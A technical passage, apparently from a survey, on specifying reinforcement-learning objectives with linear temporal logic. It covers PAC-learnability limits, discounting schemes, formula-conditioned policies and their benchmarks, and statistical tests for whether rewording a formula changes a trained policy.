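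The horizon is therefore part of the specification, even when it appears only as an episode length in the training script. Changing it from 100 to 1,000 steps reverses the best action here, even though the formula stays the same. The same reversal happens when a robot trained in short episodes then works for much longer. At one step per second, an eight-hour shift has 28,800 steps, and a robot that stays put is almost certain to touch the hazard before the shift ends.

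### Why no fixed amount of data is enough

A learner could try to avoid such mistakes by collecting more data, but it needs to know when to stop. The standard guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The learner must produce a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − η, after a number of samples fixed in advance. This number may depend on ε, η and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them.

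Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula allows this guarantee in every environment if and only if there is a finite horizon H such that the first H steps of every run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "No hazard in the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but F goal, G ¬hazard and their conjunction do not. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety formulas such as "always safe".

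The proof uses two environments that a learner can easily confuse. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state and has two actions, each of which usually leaves it there. In the first environment, a₁ leads to the goal with probability p, and a₂ leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The task is F goal. However small p is, an agent that always chooses the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that always chooses the wrong action never reaches it.

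Until the learner sees the agent leave the waiting state, the two environments look identical, and a guess that is right in one is wrong in the other. The learner therefore has at least an even chance of guessing wrong in one of them. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the guarantee requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ η, or

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\eta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With η = 0.1, the learner needs at least 1,609 samples if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is 0.000001. Since p could be even smaller, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p.

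A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has to reach the goal within 100 steps and p is 0.00001, even the right action succeeds only about once in a thousand episodes, so choosing the wrong one lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.001. Without a deadline, an event too rare to appear in the data can determine whether the agent ever reaches the goal.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula whose verdict cannot always be decided within a fixed finite horizon. For each such formula, they find a run that repeats a loop forever but whose verdict could still change after any number of repetitions. For G ¬hazard, the loop is a series of safe steps, which a hazard could interrupt at any time. They then build two environments in which the agent repeats this loop until a rare event takes it out.

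They also tested existing algorithms on the two-action example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. One was the method from Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. This method became reliable for every p with enough samples, but the number of samples it needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. The other algorithms behaved similarly.

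The theorem concerns the worst-case environment, which may be unlike the ones designers use. Alur and colleagues point out that learning from LTL often works well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes this possible. If a designer knows that every important event is fairly common, the example with a tiny p doesn't apply.

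### Objectives that give less weight to distant steps

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, extended the positive half of the result beyond LTL to rules that give each infinite run a number. A learner can have a PAC guarantee for such a rule if the rule is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps receive numbers within ε of each other.

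Discounted rewards meet the condition that two runs have values as close as required if they agree for enough initial steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, two runs that agree for the first 66 steps have returns within 0.01 of each other, whatever happens afterwards. Under an LTL formula, a run's value is either 1 or 0, so two values within 0.01 of each other must be equal. An LTL formula therefore meets the condition only if there is a fixed number of initial steps that is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

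Uniform continuity limits the number of samples the learner needs, but not its computation time. To limit computation time, Yang and colleagues require that a program can calculate the value of a run to any desired accuracy. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues used them to prove that three existing objectives are PAC-learnable: discounted reward machines, the 2019 reward scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, and the geometric version of LTL.

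Such a guarantee covers only the objective the learner optimises. If a designer replaces an LTL formula with a learnable objective, the learner may reliably find the best policy for the replacement while doing badly on the original formula. Each approach below gives up something different.

### Operators that expire

In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced, every temporal operator has a fixed probability e of expiring at each step, so the average time limit is 1/e steps. The agent succeeds at "always safe" if the operator expires before the agent becomes unsafe, and fails at "eventually goal" if the operator expires before the agent reaches the goal.

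For the robot near the hazard, staying now succeeds with probability about e/(e + 0.001). This probability is 0.91 when the limit averages 100 steps and 0.5 when it averages 1,000, while crossing succeeds with probability 0.8 in both cases. The best action changes at an average limit of about 250 steps, close to the 224 steps for a fixed horizon.

In return, the objective tolerates errors in the model. In this example, an error in the failure probability changes the chance of success by at most 1/e times the error. With e = 0.01, an error of 0.0001 changes it by at most 0.01. The learner also doesn't need to track time, because the chance of expiring is the same at every step. In Littman and colleagues' examples, adding the task to a grid of 25 cells gave only 98 states in total.

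The drawback is that slow success may count as failure. In the earlier example, the learner can either reach a target at once with probability 0.5 or wait for it with a chance of 0.01 per step. Ordinary LTL favours waiting, but geometric LTL does so only if the average time limit is longer than about 100 steps.

### Scores for early success and late failure

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues consider the meaning of geometric LTL unclear when operators are nested, as in GF charger. They instead study discounted LTL, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had introduced. This logic uses a discount factor λ below 1 to give each run a value between 0 and 1.

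- "Eventually goal" is worth λⁿ if the agent first reaches the goal at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- "Always safe" is worth 1 − λᵐ if the agent first becomes unsafe at step m, and 1 if it never does.
- "And" takes the lower of the two values, as the standard robustness score does.

Formulas with nested operators also have a definite value. For FG charger with discounts λ₁ and λ₂, a stay at the charger that begins at step n and lasts m steps has value λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), and the value of the run is that of its highest-valued stay. A smaller λ₁ puts more weight on arriving early, and a larger λ₂ puts more weight on staying long.

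Under this logic, a run that violates the original formula can score higher than one that satisfies it. The table shows the scores of two runs under F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, with the same discount for both operators.

| Run | Satisfies the LTL formula | Value at λ = 0.99 | Value at λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at step 10, hazard at step 200 | no | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Goal at step 30, never a hazard | yes | 0.74 | 0.97 |

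If these are the only two behaviours available, a learner with λ = 0.99 heads for the goal quickly and hits the hazard later, while one with λ = 0.999 takes the slower, safe route. A designer who thinks of λ as a technical setting may not expect its value to determine whether the robot hits the hazard.

Discounting can also hide a contradiction. Alur and colleagues give the example G p ∧ F ¬p, which requires p to hold forever and also to fail at some point. Under LTL every policy scores 0, and the lack of any reward may alert the designer to the mistake. In their example the agent can remain in a state where p holds or leave it permanently. Under discounted LTL, its best policy is to leave when the two clauses have about the same value, which scores about 0.5. With λ = 0.99 it leaves after 69 steps, and with λ = 0.999 after 693.

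Discounted LTL does allow a PAC guarantee, because the learner can ignore everything after T steps, where T is at least log ε / log λ for the largest λ in the formula. For ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps at λ = 0.99 and 4,603 at λ = 0.999. The designer therefore still sets a horizon, but indirectly, through λ.

If every operator has the same discount, a finite reward machine can reproduce the values exactly, and standard learning algorithms apply. If the discounts differ, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues prove this with a task in which the agent waits a random time in one state and then chooses how long to stay in the next. The longer the wait, the longer the agent should stay, so it must be able to count arbitrarily high.

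### Discounting that ignores waiting time

Many methods reward each visit to an accepting state of the automaton, and ordinary discounting then favours policies that visit often. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show how this can go wrong. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads, with probability α, to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and B only with probability α. Their expected returns are

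$$A:\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad B:\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, A earns 1.33 and B earns 1.2, so the learner correctly prefers A. At γ = 0.9, A earns 5.26 and B earns 6, so the learner prefers B and fails 40% of the time. Raising the discount factor towards 1, the usual advice for LTL, therefore makes the problem worse in this example. Voloshin and colleagues write that B wins at every γ once α is above 1/2, but the threshold in their formula is 1/(1 + γ). Still, for any γ below 1, the learner makes the wrong choice at some values of α.

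Their solution, eventual discounting, applies γ only at accepting states, not at the steps in between. Every run that satisfies the formula is worth 1/(1 − γ), however far apart its visits to accepting states are. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. This is closer to what LTL means, but the learner no longer gets a higher return for reaching accepting states sooner. Under GF charger, a robot that returns to its charger every million steps does as well as one that returns every ten.

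Eventual discounting can still choose the wrong policy, because a run can visit many accepting states and then fail. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy it selects falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

$$2\log(1/\gamma)\cdot O,$$

where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that end up violating the formula. O depends on the environment.

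O can be large, as it is for the robot that must never touch the hazard. For "always safe", every safe step is an accepting visit, so eventual discounting discounts every step, as ordinary discounting does. At γ = 0.99, staying scores about 0.91 and crossing about 0.80 after both are multiplied by 1 − γ, so the robot stays and is certain to fail eventually. Crossing becomes the better choice only when γ is above about 0.996. If staying failed with probability 0.0001 per step instead of 0.001, γ would have to be above 0.9996. The bound requires a still higher γ. With a failure probability of 0.001, the robot makes about 1,000 accepting visits before it fails, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a γ of about 0.99995.

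In 2019, Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a similar scheme but with two discount factors, a smaller one at accepting states and a larger one, still below 1, everywhere else. They proved that it leads to policies with the highest satisfaction probability, but in 2021 Alur and colleagues listed it among the methods that work only with discount factors close enough to 1.

### Keeping the formula's original meaning

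The translation into average rewards described earlier leaves the formula's meaning unchanged and doesn't need a discount factor in the objective. For the robot, an average reward of 1 per safe step correctly gives staying a value of 0 and crossing a value of 0.8. To learn from such rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* approximately solves a series of discounted problems. It proves that this method converges in the limit, which resolved a question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

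Even so, a learner that hasn't yet seen the robot fail while staying will still choose to stay, and it can't tell from its data how far it is from the best policy. Average rewards are also no more tolerant of errors than LTL, because the counterexample with a₁ and a₂ applies to them too. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) says that the average-reward translation is the only earlier method known to converge for LTL. It also notes that any learning algorithm for reachability tasks, such as F goal, can be converted into one for LTL in general.

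A learner can also return a bound on how far its policy may be from the best one, instead of guaranteeing a fixed accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger that runs for a set time and then returns a policy with such a bound. In a hard environment the bound can be 1, which gives no information about the policy but does show the designer that the data were insufficient.

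The remaining approach keeps both the formula and the PAC guarantee, but requires the designer to know a property of the environment, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability or how long it takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* notes that designers rarely know such quantities.

Suppose the designer assumes that every possible event in the environment has a probability of at least 0.01. If staying could fail, 459 steps without a failure would happen less than 1% of the time, so after seeing them the learner can conclude with some confidence that staying never fails. But if the designer is wrong and staying fails with probability 0.001, 459 steps pass without a failure 63% of the time. In those cases the learner wrongly concludes that staying will always be safe, and the robot eventually touches the hazard.

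## Training one policy to follow many formulas

Training a new policy for every formula is too slow for a warehouse robot whose orders change every few minutes. Some researchers therefore train a single formula-conditioned policy, which receives the formula as an input. In each training episode, the software draws a random formula and rewards the policy for satisfying it. Ideally, the finished policy can also satisfy formulas that were not in its training.

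Two equivalent formulas can give the policy's neural network different inputs. For example, F(a ∧ F b) means "reach a, and then reach b". The longer formula F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F b adds "eventually b", which is redundant because every run that satisfies the first formula reaches b. The software's encoding determines whether the network receives the same input for both. The examples below assume that no place is both a and b.

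### Reading the formula itself

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) gives the policy the formula's syntax tree, which has one node for each operator and proposition. A graph neural network assigns each node a vector, updates it repeatedly using the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and produces a summary of the whole tree. The policy uses this summary and its observation to choose an action.

After each step, the software updates the formula by progression, the rewriting technique described earlier. For "eventually", the rule is

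$$\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, F\psi) = \mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee F\psi,$$

where σ is the label just read. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", and either result ends the episode. A formula such as GF charger never becomes either, so the method cannot train on it.

Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy given only the current state and the remaining formula earns the same expected return as one that can use the whole history. They also show why the policy needs more than the next subgoal, using an environment with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms have a blue square, but only one has a green square and only the other has a red one. The task is either "blue, then green" or "blue, then red". A policy that receives only "reach blue" has to guess which room to enter and succeeds half the time, while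 one that receives the whole formula can always choose correctly.

The syntax tree of F(a ∧ F b) has five nodes and that of the longer formula has eight, so the network starts with different inputs. If the agent reaches b first, progression removes the redundant clause and the inputs become identical. If it reaches a first, the shorter formula becomes F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b), which is equivalent to F b, but the software needs a further simplification step to reduce it. A good simplifier could also delete the redundant clause at the start. Without one, the policy has to learn to treat the two formulas alike. Both earn the same reward on every run, so an optimal policy does equally well on each, but the network doesn't guarantee that a partly trained policy will.

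Poor simplification can change the reward. Suppose the designer adds the always-true clause "eventually key or always not key" to F goal. After the agent reaches the goal, only this clause remains. If the software doesn't recognise it as always true, the formula becomes "true" only when the agent reaches the key. To earn its reward, the agent would then have to reach a key that the task doesn't require.

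*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) presents SemLTL, a method that also tracks the remaining formula but gives the policy a list of numbers computed from it instead of the tree. The list includes the change in the formula's "trueness" that each possible label would cause. Trueness is the share of assignments that make the formula true when each outermost temporal clause is treated as an independent true-or-false variable. F(a ∧ F b) has one such clause, so its trueness is 1/2. The longer formula has two, and both must be true, so its trueness is 1/4.

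| Label read next | Change for F(a ∧ F b) | Change for F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F b |
|---|---|---|
| a | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| b | 0 | +0.25 |

These values come from applying the progression rules without any other simplification. With the redundant clause, going to b first looks as useful as going to a, although the agent will have to return to b afterwards. SemLTL also gives the policy other numbers, including some that indicate which propositions will matter after the next label, so a trained policy may still go to a first. If the translator removed the redundant clause beforehand, both formulas would have the same values.

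The choice of encoding can greatly affect learning. On tasks that a finite run can complete, SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same remaining formula and differ only in how they encode it for the policy. In a grid world with letters as goals, Abate and colleagues found success rates of 98% for SemLTL and 67% for LTL2Action on simple tasks. On harder tasks whose automata averaged about 1,000 states, the rates were 91% and 12%.

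### Reading a path through an automaton

DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the policy a plan instead of the formula. It converts the formula to a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches for every path that leads to a loop through an accepting state. Each path becomes a sequence of steps, each with a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. A second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates how well the policy would do on each sequence from its current position. The policy follows the sequence with the highest estimate until the automaton changes state, and then DeepLTL chooses again.

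For the shorter formula, the simplest automaton gives the sequence "reach a, then reach b", with nothing to avoid. If the translator detects that the longer formula is equivalent, it can produce the same automaton. Otherwise, it may add a state where b has been reached but a and then b are still required, which adds a second sequence, "reach b, then a, then b".

The extra state can also change the first sequence. Under the basic rule for building sequences, the policy must avoid any label that would take the automaton to a state other than the current one or the next one on the path. The first step then becomes "reach a while avoiding b", so the policy may make an unnecessary detour around b. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser rule, under which the policy must avoid only labels that make success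 impossible or undo progress along the path, so b is no longer forbidden. The longer sequence is still available, but the value estimates should normally favour the shorter one.

Extra states and branches can also make the search too slow. In tests by Abate and colleagues, DeepLTL failed to choose a single action within ten minutes on several groups of tasks. The automata in one of these groups had only 38 states on average, but the number of paths can grow much faster than the number of states. A redundant clause that the translator fails to remove could add many paths.

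DeepLTL also learns a separate vector for every combination of propositions that can be true together, so what it learns about "carrying a crate in region A" doesn't automatically transfer to "carrying a crate and a vase in region A". StructLTL, a method by Jackermeier and colleagues, replaces each set of labels with a short Boolean formula. Suppose the propositions are a, b, c and d, and a transition occurs on the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. The standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm reduces this list to "a and not c". The network combines learned vectors for the individual propositions, first within each "and" and then across each "or", by adding them and transforming the sum, so their order makes no difference.

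The software computes each transition's Boolean formula from a set of labels, so the result does not depend on how the designer wrote the condition. It also ignores labels that cannot occur in the environment, so the earlier clause G ¬(a ∧ b) should add nothing to the policy's input if no place is both a and b. But the software simplifies each transition separately. If a redundant temporal clause gives the automaton an extra state, as in the pair above, the extra path remains.

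An earlier version of the method, which Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) published under the same title, avoids the computation that exact minimisation requires. It builds candidate formulas from templates and chooses the shortest one that matches a given set of labels. If none matches, it lists the labels one by one. It also gives the same formula for the same set of labels, but the formula may be longer than necessary.

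Jackermeier and colleagues' results show how much such an encoding can help with unfamiliar combinations. In one simulated warehouse task, the agent had to carry a vase and a crate into region B together and put both down there. This task needed conditions that joined three propositions with "and". The training conditions joined up to three propositions in the main experiment, but at most two in a second experiment. DeepLTL's success rate on the task was 58% in the main experiment and 11% in the second, while StructLTL's was 97% and 89%.

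In another experiment, a graph network replaced StructLTL's encoder and read the syntax trees of the same minimal Boolean formulas. This version learned quickly at first, but then became unstable and ended with lower success rates. Reliable learning therefore depended on the encoder as well as on giving equivalent conditions the same form.

### Reading the whole automaton

A policy can also take the complete automaton as input. If the software first minimizes a deterministic automaton for finite runs, equivalent formulas give the same graph except for the names of the states. Graph networks can ignore those names, so F(a ∧ F b) and its longer version then produce the same input.

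This guarantee can fail if the software translates each clause separately. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) represents a task as a set of automata that the agent must satisfy together. This keeps the input small, because merging automata into one can multiply the number of states. But translating the longer formula clause by clause produces one automaton for F(a ∧ F b) and another for F b, whereas the shorter formula produces only the first. The second automaton is redundant even though each is minimal, so the network has to learn that it adds nothing, unless the software merges the two and minimises the result.

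Learning to read automata and control a robot at the same time is difficult, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues train the graph network separately first. During pretraining, the network chooses symbols directly to bring randomly generated automata to acceptance, without moving through an environment. They then freeze the network and train a policy that uses its output, a vector called an embedding. In the letter grid, policies with a frozen, pretrained network satisfied more than 95% of randomly generated tasks, while policies without pretraining barely learned.

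Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add a guarantee that two tasks receive the same embedding if and only if they are equivalent. They call two automata bisimilar if their states can be paired so that both always agree on success and failure, whatever symbols they read. To measure how far two automata are from this, they define a distance

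$$d(A, A') = \max_{\sigma}\Big\{|R(A,\sigma) - R(A',\sigma)| + \gamma\, d(A_\sigma, A'_\sigma)\Big\}.$$

Here A_σ is automaton A after it reads the symbol σ. The reward R(A, σ) is 1 if σ takes A to success, −1 if it takes A to failure, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ gives less weight to later differences. The distance is zero exactly when no sequence of symbols leads to a difference in reward.

For the two equivalent formulas, every sequence gives equal rewards, so the distance is zero. The distance between F(a ∧ F b) and F b is at least 1, because reading b immediately completes the second task but not the first. During training, a second policy searches for symbols that reveal differences between pairs of automata, and the graph network's embeddings are adjusted until the gaps between them match the distances. If training reaches the best possible solution and the network has enough capacity,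 two tasks receive the same embedding exactly when they are equivalent.

The first half of this guarantee adds little when the software has already minimised the automata, because equivalent tasks then have the same graph. The second half is more useful, because the policy cannot distinguish two tasks that have the same embedding. The usual training algorithm does not always find the best solution, but the network gave different embeddings to all the distinct automata that Yalcinkaya and colleagues sampled. Some of these had 11 to 20 states, although the training examples had at most ten.

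The guarantee covers only automata in which success and failure are both permanent. It applies to ¬hazard U goal, but not to the usual automaton for F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, because a run that has reached the goal can still fail by touching a hazard later. A designer could bring this task within the guarantee by adding a symbol for the end of the episode and declaring success only then.

Across five training runs per method, policies learned better with the new embeddings than with those from the 2024 pretraining method. The tasks involved reaching some places in order while avoiding others. The two methods have different objectives, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from giving equivalent tasks the same embedding. The improvement could come mainly from distinguishing different tasks more clearly.

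### Success on unfamiliar formulas

Guo and colleagues published SpecRLBench in April 2026 to compare formula-conditioned policies under the same conditions. It has 19 environment variants based on three settings: the letter grid, a flat area with coloured zones, and a robot arm that moves among coloured regions. In the zone environments, the robot can be a point, a car or a four-legged machine, and can use either distance sensors or camera images. Some variants have moving zones or several robots.

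They tested five methods. LTL2Action and DeepLTL are described above, and RAD-embeddings is the 2024 automaton method. GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a promising series of subgoals, and GenZ-LTL gives the policy only the current subgoal. The main test compared performance on formulas from the training distribution with performance on unfamiliar ones, which usually had longer chains of nested subgoals. Each figure below averages five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. Each cell gives the result for familiar formulas first, then for unfamiliar ones.

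| Method | Grid: success | Grid: violations | Zones: success | Zones: violations | Arm: success | Arm: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 13% → 23% | 58% → 4% | 21% → 40% | 37% → 0% | 13% → 53% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 7% → 10% | 85% → 63% | 9% → 11% | 90% → 82% | 10% → 17% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 8% → 11% | 92% → 69% | 6% → 15% | 96% → 75% | 1% → 2% |
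| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 3% → 3% | 84% → 71% | 9% → 13% | 98% → 95% | 1% → 2% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 0% → 0% | 98% → 96% | 1% → 1% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

A violation means that the agent broke a safety requirement. In episodes that were neither successes nor violations, the agent ran out of time. LTL2Action almost never succeeded on unfamiliar formulas, while GenZ-LTL's success rate fell by at most four percentage points. GenZ-LTL's policy works on one subgoal at a time, so a longer formula mostly adds more subgoals of a familiar kind. GenZ-LTL is also the only one of these methods that explicitly treats safety as a constraint during training.

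A policy that isn't given the rest of the formula does worse when an early choice affects a later subgoal. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in a version of the zone environment where all the green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. To satisfy "eventually purple and eventually green", the agent has to visit green first. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51% of episodes, compared with 90% for DeepLTL and 95% for StructLTL.

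Tasks without an end were harder for most methods. For example, when the agent had to keep returning to several letters while avoiding others, it broke a safety requirement in 37% of episodes with DeepLTL and 3% with GenZ-LTL.

### New tasks and new wordings

SpecRLBench measures whether a policy can carry out new tasks, not whether it behaves the same way under equivalent wordings of one task. A policy that takes a single minimised automaton as input has the same action probabilities for every wording, but it may fail under all of them if the task is too unfamiliar. A policy could also have equal success rates under two wordings but behave differently. For example, it could complete both F(a ∧ F b) and its longer version in 95% of episodes but go straight to a under one wording and visit b first under the other.

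LTL2Action scored low on unfamiliar formulas, which described new tasks and also had new syntax trees. Either difference could have caused the failures, so the scores do not show how sensitive LTL2Action is to wording. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to keep the task fixed and change only the tree.

None of these studies appears to have compared a trained policy's behaviour across equivalent wordings of the same specification. The closest test, in the 2024 paper by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, examined embeddings instead of actions. They took tasks represented by several automata and merged two of the automata into one, which preserves the task. The new embedding was similar to the old one.

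But the embeddings also stayed similar when a task was advanced by one step, which changes what the agent still has to do. A small distance between two embeddings can therefore mean that the tasks are the same or only that they are related. Because the policy has to act differently for some related tasks, it may respond strongly to small differences between embeddings, including those that come only from how a formula is worded.

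## Testing whether a change of formula changed the policy

A designer can test whether an edit matters by training on both versions of a formula and comparing the policies. But two policies trained on the same formula usually differ too, because each training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines its chance events. A fair test therefore checks whether policies differ more between formulas than between seeds. It also has to allow for formulas that share a best policy, since chance may then decide whether the learner's behaviour changes.

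### Generating variants and checking how they relate

If the designer starts with the until formula from the two-route example, ¬hazard U goal, a useful set of variants covers every way another formula can relate to it.

- Equivalent: F goal ∧ (¬hazard W goal). Adding "eventually goal" to weak until gives ordinary until.
- Stronger: F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, which also forbids a hazard after the goal.
- Weaker: ¬hazard W goal, which also accepts runs that never reach the goal or the hazard.
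- Incomparable: G ¬hazard. An agent that stands still satisfies this formula but not the until formula, and one that reaches the goal and later touches the hazard does the opposite.

Two weakenings of the same formula can be incomparable, meaning that neither implies the other. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses a controller for a shared data bus that assumes the bus is never locked. One weaker assumption allows locking only while nobody has access. Another allows locking at any time, as long as the bus always unlocks again. A bus that stays locked forever, with nobody ever getting access, meets only the first assumption, while a bus that locks for one step while somebody has access meets only the second.

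Spot's *ltlgrind* generates further variants by making small edits to a formula, such as removing an operator or replacing until with weak until, and can apply several edits in a row. It is meant to shrink formulas that cause errors in other software, so it produces only simpler formulas, and the designer may have to write the stronger variants by hand. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) gives a command that generates random formulas and keeps those equivalent to a chosen one. For "a U b", the results include b U (a U b) and a U (G b W b).

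The designer should then check each relation, because intuition about formulas is unreliable. The method in Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* tests whether f entails g by building one automaton for f and another for ¬g, then checking that no run satisfies both. The formulas are equivalent if each entails the other, and incomparable if neither does. If only one entails the other, that one is stronger.

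When the test fails, it also produces a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. Duret-Lutz compares G(p → F q) with G p → F q, the same bracket mistake described earlier for the resetting clause. Spot returns a run that can begin with a step where p is false. In the next step p holds and q does not, and q never holds after that. If p is "act" and q is "reset", the agent acts and then never resets as required, but the formula with the misplaced bracket still accepts the run.

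These checks apply to infinite runs, while most training uses finite ones. If neither formula contains "next", an entailment or equivalence carries over to finite runs, because repeating the last step forever doesn't change whether such a formula holds. A difference may not carry over. For example, GF charger and FG charger differ on infinite runs but are equivalent on finite ones.

To compare the two formulas correctly on finite runs, the designer can first convert both with Spot's *LTLFILT*. The conversion adds a proposition "alive" that is true during the finite run and false forever afterwards. "Eventually charger" becomes "eventually (alive and charger)", and "always charger" becomes "always (charger or not alive)". Duret-Lutz (2026), in *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL*, uses GF a and FG a to show that the older conversion produced formulas in a form that Spot's specialised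 translation could not use. The new conversion fixes this without changing what the formulas mean on finite runs.

### Scoring every policy on every formula

The designer trains policies on each variant of the formula with many seeds, keeping the environment, horizon, reward scheme and training settings the same. Software then records runs of every policy and checks each run against every formula. This needs no further training, because whether a run satisfies a formula depends only on the labels in the run.

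The table below shows the scores for the two-route example if every learner finds a best policy for its own formula. Weak until has two rows because route A and standing still are equally good under it.

| Trained on | Behaviour | Score on ¬hazard U goal | Score on F goal ∧ G ¬hazard | Score on ¬hazard W goal | Score on G ¬hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬hazard U goal | Route A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
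| F goal ∧ (¬hazard W goal) | Route A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F goal ∧ G ¬hazard | Route B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ¬hazard W goal | Route A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬hazard W goal | Standing still | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G ¬hazard | Standing still | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row shows how well a policy trained on one version of the formula satisfies the other versions. A policy trained on the until formula scores 1 on that formula and 0 on the conjunction, so a designer who wanted lasting safety can see that the until formula was the wrong one.

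Reading down a column helps to detect failed training. If a policy trained on another formula scores higher on φ than the policy trained on φ, the learner has not found the best policy for φ. The difference between the two policies may come from how hard the reward was to learn from. In one of Bacchiani's tests, an agent on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured cells in order. All 28 seeds produced a policy that satisfied the formula with a shaped reward, but none did with a sparse reward, even in checks with up to two million episodes. A designer who used different rewards for two variants of a formula could mistake such a gap for an effect of the formula.

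An average over seeds can hide differences between the policies. If half the policies trained on weak until take route A and half stand still, their average score on the until formula is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if every policy reached the goal safely in half its episodes. The table should therefore list the score for each seed, or at least the spread.

All the recorded runs also need the same length. Some training software ends an episode as soon as the agent satisfies its formula. On route A, the run would then end at the goal, before the agent drifts into the hazard, and the policy would score 1 on the conjunction instead of 0.

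### Separating the effect of the edit from the effect of the seed

Software engineers face a similar problem in mutation testing, where they introduce small faults into a program and check whether its tests detect the altered versions, called mutants. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to deep reinforcement learning by changing training settings such as the discount factor. They trained ten original agents and ten mutants for each change, in pairs that shared a random seed and sequence of starting positions.

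For each pair, they compared the numbers of successes and failures with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for differences between two proportions. They counted the pair as killed if the mutant did significantly worse. They left out pairs in which the mutant failed less often than the original, and counted the mutant as killed if at least half of the remaining pairs were killed. They also screened out, as uninformative, changes that had no detectable effect even in the starting positions used for training and changes so drastic that the mutant failed in over 90% of the cases where the original succeeded.

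Pairing the seeds and requiring agreement across several pairs are also useful for testing formulas, but the rest of the rule needs changes. A designer should include pairs in which the edited formula does better, since the question is whether behaviour changed at all. Counting successes also misses edits that change the agent's route but not its success rate.

A significant difference between two individual policies is weak evidence that a change of formula caused it. Suppose two training runs with the same formula but different seeds produce policies that succeed in 950 and 970 of 1,000 episodes. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03, correctly indicating that the policies differ, but the difference comes from the seed. The designer therefore has to treat each trained policy as one observation, however many episodes it runs. Bacchiani follows this rule when calculating confidence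 intervals.

One statistic that works this way is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It compares two groups of items using a similarity function k, called a kernel. Here, the items could be policies, each described by how often it visits each state. If X and X′ are random policies trained on one formula, and Y and Y′ are random policies trained on the other, then

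$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)].$$

The first two terms measure how similar the policies are within each group, and the last measures how similar they are across groups. If the formula makes no difference, the terms cancel to zero. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual estimate from samples, which averages k over pairs of different items within each group and over all pairs across groups.

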